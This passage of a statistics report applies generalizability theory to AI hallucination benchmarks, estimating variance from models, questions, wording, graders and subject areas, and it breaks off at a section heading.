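For an evaluation with these four questions, the two coefficients are

G = 97 / (97 + 12/4) = 0.97

Φ = 97 / (97 + 102.7/4 + 12/4) = 0.77

The whole gap comes from the error due to question difficulty, 102.7/4 = 25.7. Its square root is about 5, so another draw of four questions could easily move all three rates up or down by five points, and Model B's 20% might have been 15% or 25%. This error cancels when models are compared with each other, so the table supports a ranking much better than it supports a claim that B's rate is below 25%.

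The variance of the three published averages is 100, which is too large by 12/4 = 3 because part of the spread between the averages is error. Subtracting the average squared standard error corrects this. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same bias in a plug-in method that estimates each model's ability and then takes the variance of the estimates. The correction is small in this table but can be large elsewhere. With 100 right-or-wrong questions, σ²(m) = 0.0025 and σ²(mq,e) = 0.1075, the published rates would have a variance of about 0.0036, or 43% more than the real variance between models.

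### Adding wording, format and grader

If models, questions, wordings, formats and graders were all crossed, the score would have 31 components: five main effects, 25 interactions among two, three or four of them, and a five-way interaction combined with chance. The worked design avoids such a large model by analysing each format separately. For short answers, leaving subject areas aside, the variance of one verdict is

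σ²(X) = σ²(m) + σ²(q) + σ²(w) + σ²(g) + σ²(mq) + σ²(mw) + σ²(mg) + σ²(qw) + σ²(qg) + σ²(wg) + σ²(mqw) + σ²(mqg) + σ²(mwg) + σ²(qwg) + σ²(mqwg,e)

The grader component σ²(g) is the variation among graders in overall strictness. The interaction σ²(mg) is large if some graders are harsher on particular models, and σ²(qg) is large if graders disagree about particular questions, for instance because the answer key is ambiguous.

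The format terms come from comparing the separate analyses of the two formats. Suppose the model component is 0.004 for short answers and 0.006 for paragraphs, and the models' universe scores in the two formats have a covariance of 0.003. The covariance is the variance common to both formats, so σ²(m) = 0.003. Subtracting it from the average of the two model components, 0.005, leaves 0.002 for σ²(mf), the interaction between model and format. Because format is a fixed facet, the variance of real differences between models, averaged over both formats, includes half of that interaction and equals 0.003 + 0.002/2 = 0.004.

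Estimating the components takes the same kind of subtraction as before, with more terms. The mean square for the model-by-grader interaction contains σ²(mg), but also σ²(mwg), σ²(mqg) and the residual. Removing them gives

σ²(mg) = [MS(mg) − MS(mwg) − MS(mqg) + MS(mqwg,e)] / (n_q × n_w)

where n_q and n_w are the numbers of questions and wordings. Each of the four mean squares has its own sampling error, which is one reason why small interactions are hard to estimate.

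### Three methods of estimation

The method used so far, equating observed and expected mean squares, makes few assumptions. The conditions of each random facet have to be a random sample and the effects have to be uncorrelated, but the effects don't need to be normally distributed. The method is also easy to check. For *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, a second implementation reproduced, to six decimal places, the estimates from 14,400 essay scores.

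The simple formulas for estimating variance components need a score in every cell of the table. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 possible outcomes, such as shutdown, using five types of prompt. Only 158 of the 3,000 cells had no usable score, but these gaps were concentrated in three models. The largest complete block that kept every outcome and prompt type therefore contained five models and 62.5% of the cells, and its results describe only those five models.

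In the version of the worked design with fewer gradings, three graders mark the answers to 80 questions and only one marks the rest, so the table of scores has deliberate gaps. *Restricted maximum likelihood* (REML) can still use every grading. It finds the variance components that make the observed scores most probable, after allowing for the overall average and any fixed effects. On a complete table with no negative estimates, it gives the same results as the mean-squares method, so it would also return 97, 102.7 and 12 for the three models above. Messing used REML for a model with separate terms for items, prompts and their interactions.

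REML assumes that effects are normally distributed and that the chance of a score being missing depends only on the observed data. Refusals probably violate the second assumption when the hallucination rate is calculated over attempted questions, because a model may decline the questions it would have answered wrongly. The worked design avoids this problem by using the rate over all questions.

REML often estimates a variance component as exactly zero when there are few conditions. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, applied it to seven models from three families. The study measured how well a model's internal activity distinguishes test situations from ordinary use, not how often the model makes factual errors. The estimated component for families was zero, and the coefficient for generalizing across families with one prompt was 0.00002. Adding a fourth family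 raised that coefficient sharply. Neither result gives much support for a claim about model families in general.

*Bayesian estimation* combines the data with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different values of each component were before the data were seen. It produces a distribution of plausible values for each component rather than a single estimate. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 29,923 verdicts from nine benchmarks of AI agents. Each verdict recorded whether a task succeeded, and the data lacked most combinations of model and scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions).

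The prior can keep an estimate reasonable when the data are sparse, but it can't replace missing information. In the data of Hardy and colleagues, 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark. This makes a scaffold's general effect hard to separate from its effect on that benchmark, so the estimates depend heavily on the prior. The prior's scale also has to suit the units. The prior for each standard deviation had a scale of 2.5, which is generous in log-odds. The same scale would favour values that are much too small for the table of three models, whose universe scores have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

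Bayesian estimation makes it easy to carry uncertainty through to G and Φ. Hardy and colleagues calculated their coefficients for every draw from the posterior distribution, as did *Knowledge without Wisdom*, which gives each coefficient its own interval. The computation is slow, however. The full model took about five and a half hours on a laptop processor.

The mean-squares method is a good place to start for a complete table because every step is visible. REML is the natural choice for a table with gaps, and Bayesian estimation is worth the extra work when some facets have few conditions. If the methods give very different estimates of a component from the same data, the data probably don't contain enough information about it.

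### Right-or-wrong scores

Many hallucination benchmarks record only whether an answer was false (1) or not (0). If a model has probability p of giving a false answer to a question, a single verdict has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 10%, and about 0.01 when p is 1%. This chance variation remains even after the model, question, wording and grader are known.

On the probability scale, this noise and all the other components add up to P(1 − P), where P is the overall hallucination rate. The total variance is 0.16 for a benchmark with a rate of 20%, but only 0.0196 for one with a rate of 2%. A component of 0.005 is therefore about 3% of the total on the first benchmark and about 26% on the second.

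Repeated runs separate this noise from the interaction between model and question. If two runs disagreed on 12% of the verdicts in the example with 100 questions, noise would account for 0.06 of the combined 0.1075 and the interaction for the other 0.0475. If the runs never disagreed, the interaction would account for all 0.1075, meaning each model would have its own stable set of questions it gets wrong.

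The mean-squares method still works with zeros and ones, but an additive model can predict impossible values. Even in the table of percentages, it predicted −2% for model A on question 1. The usual remedy is to model the *log-odds*, ln[p/(1 − p)], which can take any value. For models and questions, this gives

ln[p(mq) / (1 − p(mq))] = μ + a(m) + b(q) + c(mq)

where a(m), b(q) and c(mq) are the effects of the model, the question and their interaction. A regression of this kind with random effects is a *generalized linear mixed model*, or GLMM. One way to picture it is as a hidden continuous score, with a false answer whenever that score is above a threshold. The random part of the hidden score follows a logistic distribution, whose variance is π²/3, or about 3.29. That number takes the place of the p(1 − p) noise and is the same for every question.

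The log-odds and probability scales give different variance shares because the same step in log-odds changes the probability by different amounts, depending on where it starts. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 50% chance of a false answer to 73%, but raises a 2% chance only to about 5%. Differences between models or wordings therefore look small on the probability scale when almost all answers are correct.

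An interaction between model and question can appear in percentage points but not in log-odds. Suppose model A hallucinates 1% of the time on an easy question and 20% of the time on a hard one, and model B's odds of hallucinating are three times as high on both. Model B's rates are then about 3% and 43%. The gap between the models is the same on both questions in log-odds, so there is no interaction on that scale. In percentage points, the gap grows from 2 to 23, and an analysis of variance would show a sizeable interaction.

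Messing analysed the same MMLU data both ways. Variation between questions within categories was the largest component in both, at 72.2% of the variance in the original analysis and 71.4% in the log-odds version. Prompt wording's share rose from 2.7% to 6.1%, so anyone comparing wording effects between studies needs to know which scale each one used.

It makes sense to report variance components for a published hallucination rate on the probability scale, because readers see percentages and want to know the error in percentage points. Log-odds are often better for fitting the model, especially when rates are near zero. An evaluator can use both scales by fitting the model in log-odds, simulating probabilities of a false answer from it, and calculating the variance components of those probabilities. Without this conversion, a coefficient in log-odds is only a rough guide to the reliability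 of the percentages on a leaderboard, as Hardy and colleagues warn about their own results.

### The models in NIST AI 800-3

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed GLMMs as a standard tool for AI evaluation. Its publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, AI 800-3) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all the questions that might have been included. In the terms of generalizability theory, questions are fixed in benchmark accuracy and random in generalized accuracy.

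The difference affects the intervals more than the estimates. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 models on GPQA-Diamond (advanced science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, one model is better on these questions, but there isn't enough evidence that it would be better on a new set.

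The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. More trials per question can narrow the intervals, and a GLMM narrows them further if its extra assumptions hold. One assumption is the shape of the distribution of question difficulties, which evaluators can partly check against the data.

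The GLMM also splits the variance into a part between questions and a part within questions, which is the inconsistency when a model answers the same question again. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, Penguins in a Table, which asks about small tables of data, and Formal Fallacies, which asks whether arguments are valid. The penguin task had more variance between questions and less within them. This makes sense for right-or-wrong scores, because two tasks with the same average accuracy have the same total variance on the probability scale, so more variance in one part tends to mean less in the other.

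These benchmarks measure accuracy, not hallucination. Applying the approach to a hallucination rate would require a rule for scoring refusals. If AI graders mark the answers, the analysis would also need variance terms for the graders.

### Negative estimates

The mean-squares method can produce a negative estimate, even though a variance can't be negative. If the mean square for models in the table had been 8 instead of 400, the estimated model component would have been (8 − 12)/4 = −1. The models' averages would have been closer together than the residual variation alone would normally make them.

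Small studies often give a negative estimate of σ²(m), even when the models differ. Suppose σ²(m) were 12, the same as the residual component, so that the models' universe scores had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With normally distributed effects, a study of three models and four questions would still give a negative estimate about 18% of the time.

Researchers usually replace negative estimates with zero, as both *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* and Hung did. Hung also named the affected components. In separate analyses of the 15 outcomes, the estimated model component was negative for four, including the loss of memory between conversations. The study therefore could not detect stable differences between the five models on those outcomes, though the models may still differ.

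A variance component can also be estimated as zero because of rescaling rather than sampling error. Hung put the scores for each combination of model and prompt type on a common scale, which removed any differences between the models' averages and so made the model component zero. The same would happen in a hallucination study if someone standardised each model's scores separately. Evaluators can avoid this by rescaling all the models' scores together or by not rescaling them.

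### Few models, wide intervals

The estimate of 97 for the model component is imprecise because it comes from only three models, which leaves two degrees of freedom. If the effects are normal, an approximate 95% interval runs from 24 to about 3,900. In standard deviations, that is 5 to 63 percentage points, and the upper end is impossible for a percentage. The interval for G runs from 0.78 to 0.999, so the estimated coefficient of 0.97 is weak evidence that a new group of models would be just as easy to rank.

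Even with 42 systems, Anand found that the interval for the system component was wider than the estimate. Anand estimated the smallest detectable difference between two systems much more precisely, with an interval of about ±7%, because it depends only on the error components, which were estimated from tens of thousands of judgments. Evaluators who have tested few models should therefore report the error in percentage points first and treat G as a rough figure.

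The results of Hardy and colleagues show the same thing within a single analysis. On the log-odds scale, the estimated standard deviation was 0.78 for models and 0.79 for scaffolds. The 95% interval was 0.52 to 1.07 for the 54 models and 0.06 to 1.74 for the 13 scaffolds. Although the two estimates are nearly equal, scaffolds could matter hardly at all or more than twice as much as estimated.

Ratios of components are even less certain. One set of prompts in Noël's study appeared to interact with the models 7.4 times as strongly as another, but the interval for that ratio ran from 1.03 to 52.8. Noël therefore claims only that the first interaction is larger. When Noël repeated the study on two other groups of models, the G coefficient for a single prompt ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three groups. All of these values are poor, so the conclusion about using one prompt still holds,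 even though no single value is reliable.

### Prompts that share parts

Noël's study also contains an error, which the paper identifies and corrects. The study combined six descriptions of a test situation with six descriptions of ordinary use, giving 36 pairs. The G coefficient is 0.629 when the pairs are treated as 36 independent prompts, but 0.257 when they are treated as a 6 × 6 crossing.

The 36 pairs contain only 12 different texts. If one description of a test situation happens to favour a certain model, it does so in all six pairs that include it. Averaging over the 36 pairs therefore averages that effect over six descriptions, not 36. For a crossing of n_a by n_b parts, Noël derives the amount of error that the simpler analysis misses:

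(1 − df_a/df_t) × σ²(ma)/n_a + (1 − df_b/df_t) × σ²(mb)/n_b

Here σ²(ma) and σ²(mb) are the variances of the interactions between the models and each of the two sets of parts. The degrees of freedom are df_a = n_a − 1, df_b = n_b − 1 and df_t = n_a × n_b − 1. With six parts in each set, the factor is 1 − 5/35 = 6/7, so an analysis that treats the 36 prompts as independent leaves out six sevenths of the error from each interaction.

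This could easily happen in a hallucination study, because evaluators often build prompts from interchangeable parts. Six opening sentences and six closing instructions produce 36 prompts, but these prompts reuse the same six openings and six closings. The worked design combines three openings with three format endings, so its nine prompts are not independent wordings. The analysis needs a separate label for each part. A reader given only the 36 finished prompts may not be able to see the problem.

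### Checking the estimator on synthetic data

Running an analysis on artificial data with a known answer is the safest way to find out what it can detect. *The Generalizability-Theory Core*, a guide to the R package aiEvalR, gives a basic example. It simulates scores for 20 cases under three prompts, two models and two runs, using effects of known size, and then estimates the variance components. The case is the object of measurement in that example, so someone ranking models would have to make the model the object of measurement instead.

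One artificial data set shows that the software runs and gives sensible answers. It provides little evidence about the accuracy of the estimates, especially for a facet with two conditions. The evaluator needs a few hundred data sets with the same effects to see whether the estimates are right on average and how much they vary.

Generating data in which the facet has no effect is just as important. Even then, the facet's estimated share of variance can be well above zero, because estimates are noisy and negative ones are set to zero. With three equally good models and four questions, about 58% of estimates of the model component would be negative. Setting these to zero raises the average estimate above zero, even though the models don't differ.

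Hung used such a check after finding that 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's changed with the type of prompt. Hung created 200 artificial studies of the same size, in which each model had one set of preferences and the type of prompt had no effect on them. The analysis still attributed an average of 27.8% of the variance to the prompt type. In 95% of the artificial studies the figure was at most 36.5%, and the highest was 44.2%. The measured 87.6% is clearly more than an artefact, but a result of 30% would not have been evidence that the prompt type had an effect.

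For hallucination data, an evaluator could test the wording components in four steps:

1. Estimate each model's probability of a false answer to each question, and use the same probability under all three wordings.
2. Draw new verdicts at random from those probabilities, keeping the same missing answers and the same assignment of graders as in the real study.
3. Run the complete analysis on the new data, including the replacement of negative estimates with zero.
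4. Repeat this several hundred times and compare the real wording components with the results.

If a real component is no larger than most of the artificial ones, there is no good evidence of a wording effect. The evaluator should then add a wording effect large enough to matter, say three percentage points, and run the check again. If the analysis usually misses the added effect, the study was too small to rule out a wording effect of that size.

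### What a percentage is a share of

Most papers report variance components as percentages of a total that differs from paper to paper, so the percentages are easy to misread. The table of three models shows how much they change with the choice of total.

| Component | Estimate | Share of the variance of one score | Share of the variance of a four-question average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 97 | 45.8% | 77.2% |
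| Questions | 102.7 | 48.5% | 20.4% |
| Residual | 12 | 5.7% | 2.4% |

Questions are the largest source of variation in a single score, but averaging over four questions divides the question component by four. The model component stays the same, because averaging over questions doesn't make the models more alike. The two columns of percentages therefore differ, though both are correct.

The same change appears in real data. In *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, the residual accounts for 34.1% of the variance of a single essay score, and differences between candidates account for 31.1%. Each candidate's final score is an average of 48 scores. In the variance of that average, the residual's share falls to about 1.7% and the share from differences between candidates rises to about 76%.

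Anand and Noël also report shares of the variance of a single score, while Messing reports shares of the variance of an average. In Messing's safety data, differences between repeated runs were large for individual answers but contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average, because the average covered many items, prompts, graders and runs. Comparing that figure with a single-score percentage from Anand would therefore not show that Messing's models were more consistent.

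Other papers leave part of the variance out of the total. Hung's 87.6% is one component's share of the sum of just two, both of which concern differences between models. The same component is 18.6% of all the variance. On the log-odds scale, the total may or may not include the fixed variance of 3.29 for chance. Based on the estimates of Hardy and colleagues, differences between tasks within a benchmark make up about 30% of the variance with that term and 36% without it.

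To compare two studies, a reader has to recover the variance components. If a paper gives shares of the variance of an average, the reader can multiply each share by the number of conditions it was averaged over to get the proportions for a single score. In the table above, multiplying the question share (20.4%) and the residual share (2.4%) by 4 restores their original proportion to the models' 77.2%. This only works if the paper reports how many questions, wordings, graders and runs went into the average. The two studies also have to use the same scale and treat refusals the same way. Evaluators can spare readers this work by publishing the components in their original units, along with these counts.

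## How much comes from the questions and the subject area

Questions usually account for much more of the variance in a benchmark's scores than the models do. This often isn't a serious problem for comparing models, because shared difficulty cancels when they answer the same questions.

When questions are nested in subject areas, as in the worked design, a question can be hard because its whole area is hard or because it is hard for its area. Writing a for the area and q:a for a question within its area, the variance of a single verdict is

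σ²(X) = σ²(m) + σ²(a) + σ²(q:a) + σ²(ma) + σ²(mq:a,e)

The area component, σ²(a), is large if, for example, all models make more errors about law than about geography. The question component, σ²(q:a), is large if some law questions are much harder than others. The model-by-area interaction, σ²(ma), is large if some models are relatively strong in law and others in medicine. The last component is the residual.

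With shared questions, σ²(a) and σ²(q:a) affect only the level of the rates, while the interactions can also change the ranking. Here are the hallucination rates of two invented models:

| | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 10% |
| Model B | 26% | 12% |

Both models do worse in law than in medicine, which is the area effect. B is better in law and A is better in medicine, which is the interaction. On a benchmark with three law questions for every medical one, A's hallucination rate is 25% and B's is 22.5%. With the proportions reversed, the rates drop to 15% for A and 15.5% for B, so A now has the lower rate. If B had been four points better than A in both areas, changing the mix would still have changed both rates, but B would have had the lower rate on every mix.

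### One benchmark, two scores

*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few generalizability analyses that include a hallucination score. Its benchmark, Whiteboard, sets creative tasks with firm limits, such as writing a story that respects a sheet of facts or planning a repair with only the listed tools. Each answer gets two scores under fixed rules, one for imagination (new ideas that the prompt allows) and one for hallucination (content the prompt doesn't support). The study gave the same 80 tasks to 79 models, with one answer per task. The variance analysis covers the 58 models that had a usable answer to every task.

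In the paper's headline results, tasks account for 74.5% of the variance in the imagination score and models for 0.41%, with G = 0.567 and Φ = 0.248. The summary table lists these two coefficients without naming the score, but an appendix identifies them as the imagination values and gives separate ones for hallucination (G = 0.765 and Φ = 0.663).

Tang and colleagues don't give the variance shares for hallucination, but the two coefficients are enough to calculate them. If G is 0.765, the relative error with 80 tasks is (1 − 0.765)/0.765 = 0.307 times the model component. The residual component for a single task is 80 × 0.307 = 24.6 times the model component. The same calculation with Φ gives 40.7 for the residual and task components together, so the task component is 16.1 times the model component.

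| Whiteboard score | Tasks | Models | Interaction and chance | G | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagination | 74.5% | 0.41% | 25.1% | 0.567 | 0.248 |
| Hallucination | 39% | 2.4% | 59% | 0.765 | 0.663 |

The hallucination score therefore separates the models better than the imagination score does, even though both come from the same answers. A second experiment, in which 43 of the models answered at two temperature settings, supports this. The models' rankings at the two settings correlated at 0.877 for hallucination and 0.585 for imagination.

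Whiteboard's hallucination score is broader than a rate of false answers because it includes missed instructions and wrongful refusals as well as invented details and contradictions. Its variance components are the closest published match for a hallucination benchmark with shared questions, but they are only a rough guide to one that tests factual recall.

To find out how much giving the models the same tasks helped to detect differences between them, Tang and colleagues compared the imagination scores of all 1,653 pairs of the 58 models using two tests. One test compared the two models task by task and found a significant difference in 54 pairs. The other treated the two sets of 80 scores as unrelated samples and found no significant differences.

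Ignoring the pairing counts differences in task difficulty as random error. With the variance components above, this roughly doubles the standard error of a difference between two models. Even with pairing, a typical difference in imagination between two models is only about 1.1 standard errors, which explains why so few pairs were distinguishable. For the hallucination score, a typical difference is about 1.8 standard errors, so the same test would probably distinguish more pairs. Ignoring the pairing there would raise the standard error by only about 29%.

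### Why a small model share can be enough

A model share of 2.4% can support a ranking, because it is a share of the variance of a single score and a ranking uses averages over many tasks. On Whiteboard, 80 tasks give a G of 0.765 for hallucination, and 400 similar tasks would raise it to about 0.94.

Shares of variance also make differences look smaller than they are, because variance is in squared units. On a benchmark with an average hallucination rate of 20%, a single right-or-wrong verdict has a variance of 0.16. If models account for 1% of that, their variance component is 0.0016, and the standard deviation of their true rates is the square root of that, or four percentage points. Models one standard deviation below and above the average would then hallucinate at rates of 16% and 24%, a difference that would matter to most users.

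Models account for much more of the variance in the code hallucination benchmark described in *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026). Its 270 programming requests cannot be fulfilled because, for example, they ask for something mathematically impossible or name a software package that doesn't exist. Refusing such a request is a right answer, so it does not count as a hallucination. The 17 models, all with publicly available weights, hallucinated on 54% of the requests and refused 31%. On 91 similar requests that were possible, the models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 answers, so the better models did not get their low hallucination rates by refusing everything.

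In this study, "prompt identity" explains 34% of the variance in outcomes and model identity explains 15%. Each prompt is a different question rather than a rewording of another. Each request also appears in only one of ten framings, such as a message from someone on a deadline. The 34% therefore includes any effect of the framing, which the data can't separate from the difficulty of the request itself.

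The models' rates range from 23% to 90%, with a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. The variance of these rates is 15% of the variance of a single verdict, so the published figures appear to be shares of the sum of squares. Converting them to variance components gives about 31% for requests and 16% for models. With either set of figures, G for the 270 requests is about 0.99 and Φ is about 0.98.

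As on AA-Omniscience, the coefficients are higher because the models vary widely, from small ones released in 2023 to one with 671 billion parameters. The five best models have hallucination rates between 23% and 40%. If the error is about the same for them as for the full set, G among those five is roughly 0.90.

The same data show why overlapping confidence intervals can mislead. Gemma 4 31B hallucinated on 29% of the requests, with an interval of 24% to 35%, and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on 37%, with an interval of 31% to 43%. Each interval is for one model's own rate, so it includes absolute error that cancels when the models are compared. The eight-point difference has a standard error of about 3.2 points, based on the average residual for all 17 models, so the difference is probably real.

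Some questions add to the question component without helping to rank the models. All 17 models hallucinated on eleven of the questions, and none did on another ten. Removing these 21 would change every model's rate but not the ranking.

### When difficulty has a known cause

A question's difficulty may depend partly on how often the fact appears in a model's training data. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, tested this by asking three models who wrote 9,108 academic papers, given each paper's title and year. Because the training data of commercial models is secret, they used each paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often it appeared in that data.

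The main error rate is the share of distinct names across the true list and the model's list that appear in only one of them. It counts missing authors as well as invented ones, though the share of invented names alone follows almost the same pattern. The instructions gave the models no way to decline, so the rates are for forced answers and may be higher than in ordinary use.

For papers with at most two citations, the error rate was above 98% for all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 36.4% for GPT-4o, 36.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 16.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. After allowing for the paper's field, age, number of authors and title length, each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about a third.

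The error rate therefore depends heavily on which papers the evaluator picks. Zhong and colleagues aimed for equal numbers from 13 ranges of citation counts, which gives highly cited papers far more weight than they have in the literature. In their full collection of 1.92 million papers, 37% have at most two citations and only about 1.5% have more than 256. If each range counts equally, about 79% of the names the models gave were invented. Weighting each range by how common its papers are raises the figure to about 95% for the same answers.

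Difficulty can also affect how well a test separates models. The three models are almost indistinguishable on obscure papers because they all fail, but Claude is nearly 20 points ahead on the most cited ones. A benchmark of only very hard questions would have a small model component even if the models differed a lot on questions people are more likely to ask. Questions that are too easy have the same effect.

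GPT-4o's error rate ranged from 85.0% in physics to 97.1% in materials science. Differences between fields account for only about 2.5% of the variance between individual papers, because papers within a field differ so much. With citations and the other properties held constant, the share is about 2%. All three models had their highest error rates in materials science and chemistry and their lowest in computer science and physics, so the field mostly affected the level of the error rate, not the models' ranking.

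Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the wording of the instructions could explain the citation result. They ran DeepSeek-R1 on 1,004 of the papers with the original instructions, an emotional version that stressed care, and an authoritative version written for an expert persona. The average error rates were 86.4%, 86.2% and 86.8%, and the correlation between citations and errors barely changed. This is good evidence that the citation pattern doesn't depend on tone. The check used only one model, so it can't show whether wording affects some models more than others.

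### Does the best model change with the subject?

Model rankings varied by subject area in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which compared 36 models on 6,000 questions from six domains. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score overall and led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

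Some of these changes of leader may be due to chance. Claude 4.1 Opus answered about 36% of all the questions correctly and 31% incorrectly. With those proportions and about 1,000 questions in a domain, a net score has a standard error of about 2.6 points from question sampling, on a scale from −100 to 100. A lead of one or two points would therefore be weak evidence that one model is better than another. Picking the top model out of 36 in each domain also favours models that happened to get questions that suited them.

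The public version of the benchmark is much too small for such comparisons. Its 600 questions give about 100 per domain, which would raise the standard error to about eight points. Jackson and colleagues warn that its results by domain are unreliable. The close agreement between public and private questions on the current version is in overall scores, not in scores for single domains.

The domain leaders named in the paper are all models from 2025. In the version released in October 2026, Artificial Analysis ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first overall with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. Its colour chart of the domain results is scaled separately within each domain, which removes the area component. Readers can therefore compare models within law or within health, but can't tell which of the two is harder. The older result is still evidence that the lead can change between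 subjects, but it doesn't show which model to choose now.

A finding from another benchmark seems to contradict this. *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (2025) tested the factual accuracy of 14 models on a question set called FactualBench. Largely the same domains were hard for all the models, and no domain was among one model's five best and another model's five worst.

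The two findings are compatible because FactualBench compares domains within each model, whereas AA-Omniscience compares models within each domain. In the invented example, both models do worse on law than on medicine, but each leads in one of the two. The leader can change between domains whenever the interaction is large compared with the gap between the top models, even if it is tiny compared with the differences between domains. Such changes are therefore most likely among the best models, whose average scores tend to be close.

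The interaction in the code benchmark is clearer because it appears across whole groups of models. The table gives hallucination rates for two families of requests.

| Model size | Mathematically or logically impossible | Plausible but nonexistent software |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% |

The largest models are 52 points better than the smallest on impossible tasks, but only 27 points better on nonexistent software. The gap is also larger for impossible tasks on the log-odds scale (2.4 against 1.5), so the compression of rates near 100% doesn't fully explain the difference. Even DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, hallucinated on all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages, while the smaller MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, did so on half.

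These groups differ in numerical precision as well as size. Dasu and colleagues ran models of up to 32 billion parameters at reduced precision and larger ones at full precision, which may have added to the gap. A better comparison is between gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, which have much the same training. Both hallucinated on 46% of the requests overall. The larger model's rate was four percentage points lower on impossible tasks and one point higher on nonexistent software.

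### Why a few areas say little about the rest

If the tested areas are a random sample of a larger set, the interaction between models and areas becomes a source of error. With n_a areas and n_q questions in each, the relative error is

σ²(δ) = σ²(ma) / n_a + σ²(mq:a,e) / (n_a × n_q)

Adding questions within each area shrinks only the second term, so an evaluator who wants to shrink the first has to add areas. If the areas are fixed, the first term counts as real differences between models rather than as error.

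The invented benchmark from the start of the report had a model component of 0.0025 and a residual of 0.1075. Suppose that 0.001 of the residual is really the interaction between models and subject areas.

| Areas | Questions per area | G for these areas only | G for areas in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 0.998 | 0.91 |

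The first three designs use 200 questions each. Putting all 200 in one area gives the highest coefficient for a claim about that area and the lowest for a claim about factual knowledge in general. The last design has a hundred times as many questions, but because they cover only four areas, its coefficient for factual knowledge in general can't rise above 0.91. Its coefficient of 0.998 applies only to claims about those four areas, so an evaluator who used it for claims about other areas would be far too confident.

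Even the last column is optimistic for most real benchmarks, because it assumes that the evaluator drew the subject areas at random. Jackson and colleagues chose their six domains for economic importance, growing use of language models and the need for factual precision. These are sensible reasons, and a law firm or a hospital can use the results for its own field. But the formula does not justify extending the results to sport, cooking or local history, which probably differ from the chosen domains in how much has been written about them and how reliable that writing is.

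Hallucination rates can differ greatly between subject areas that look alike. Averaged over all 17 models in the code benchmark, the hallucination rate was 94% for nonexistent packages in the main JavaScript registry, 63% for Python packages and 33% for Java libraries. Testing only Java would have badly underestimated the problem for a team that works in JavaScript. Similarly, testing only impossible tasks would have given a rate of 32% for the largest models, when the same models had a rate of 85% on nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages.

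A single average over areas is therefore most useful to readers whose questions have the same mix of areas as the benchmark. For other readers, evaluators can publish each model's rate in each area and the number of questions it is based on. These readers can then weight the areas to match their own use. In the invented example, a law firm would choose model B and a hospital would choose model A.

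## How much comes from prompt wording and answer format

Rewording questions often changes many of a model's individual answers but barely changes its average score. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 models on eight benchmarks of factual errors, using 10 to 50 versions of each prompt. The table shows the results for GPT-NeoX-20B on three of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What varied | Versions | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across versions | Questions whose answer changed |
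|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Order of six worked examples | 50 | 20.1% | 1.3 points | 23% |
| Wiki-FACTOR (Wikipedia facts) | Automatic paraphrases | 10 | 45.7% | 1.4 points | 42% |
| Med-HALT (medical knowledge) | Order of the answer options | 20 | 29.0% | 0.4 points | 52% |

The contrast between stable accuracy and changing answers is greatest on Med-HALT. For most models in the main results, accuracy had a standard deviation of less than half a point, yet the answers to at least half the questions changed. Llama3-8B-Instruct was an exception, with changes on 31% of questions.

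The average can stay the same because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong under one wording. Under another, it gets 15 of those right but 15 new ones wrong. The hallucination rate is 30% both times, so the wording component is zero, even though 30 verdicts have changed. The variance from the interaction between question and wording, together with any chance variation, is half the disagreement rate of 0.30. This comes to 0.15, which is most of the total variance of 0.21.

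The Med-HALT result has the same structure. At 29% accuracy, a single right-or-wrong verdict has a variance of about 0.206. The variance of GPT-NeoX-20B's accuracy across the 20 option orders is about 0.00002, so the general effect of option order accounts for at most about 0.01% of the variance of a verdict. Nearly all of the influence of option order is on particular questions.

Guessing would also produce this pattern. A model that always picked the first of five options would be right about a fifth of the time in any order, but reordering the options would change its answer to almost every question. Ganesh and colleagues suspect that the models were effectively guessing on much of Med-HALT.

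### How often is "at least once"?

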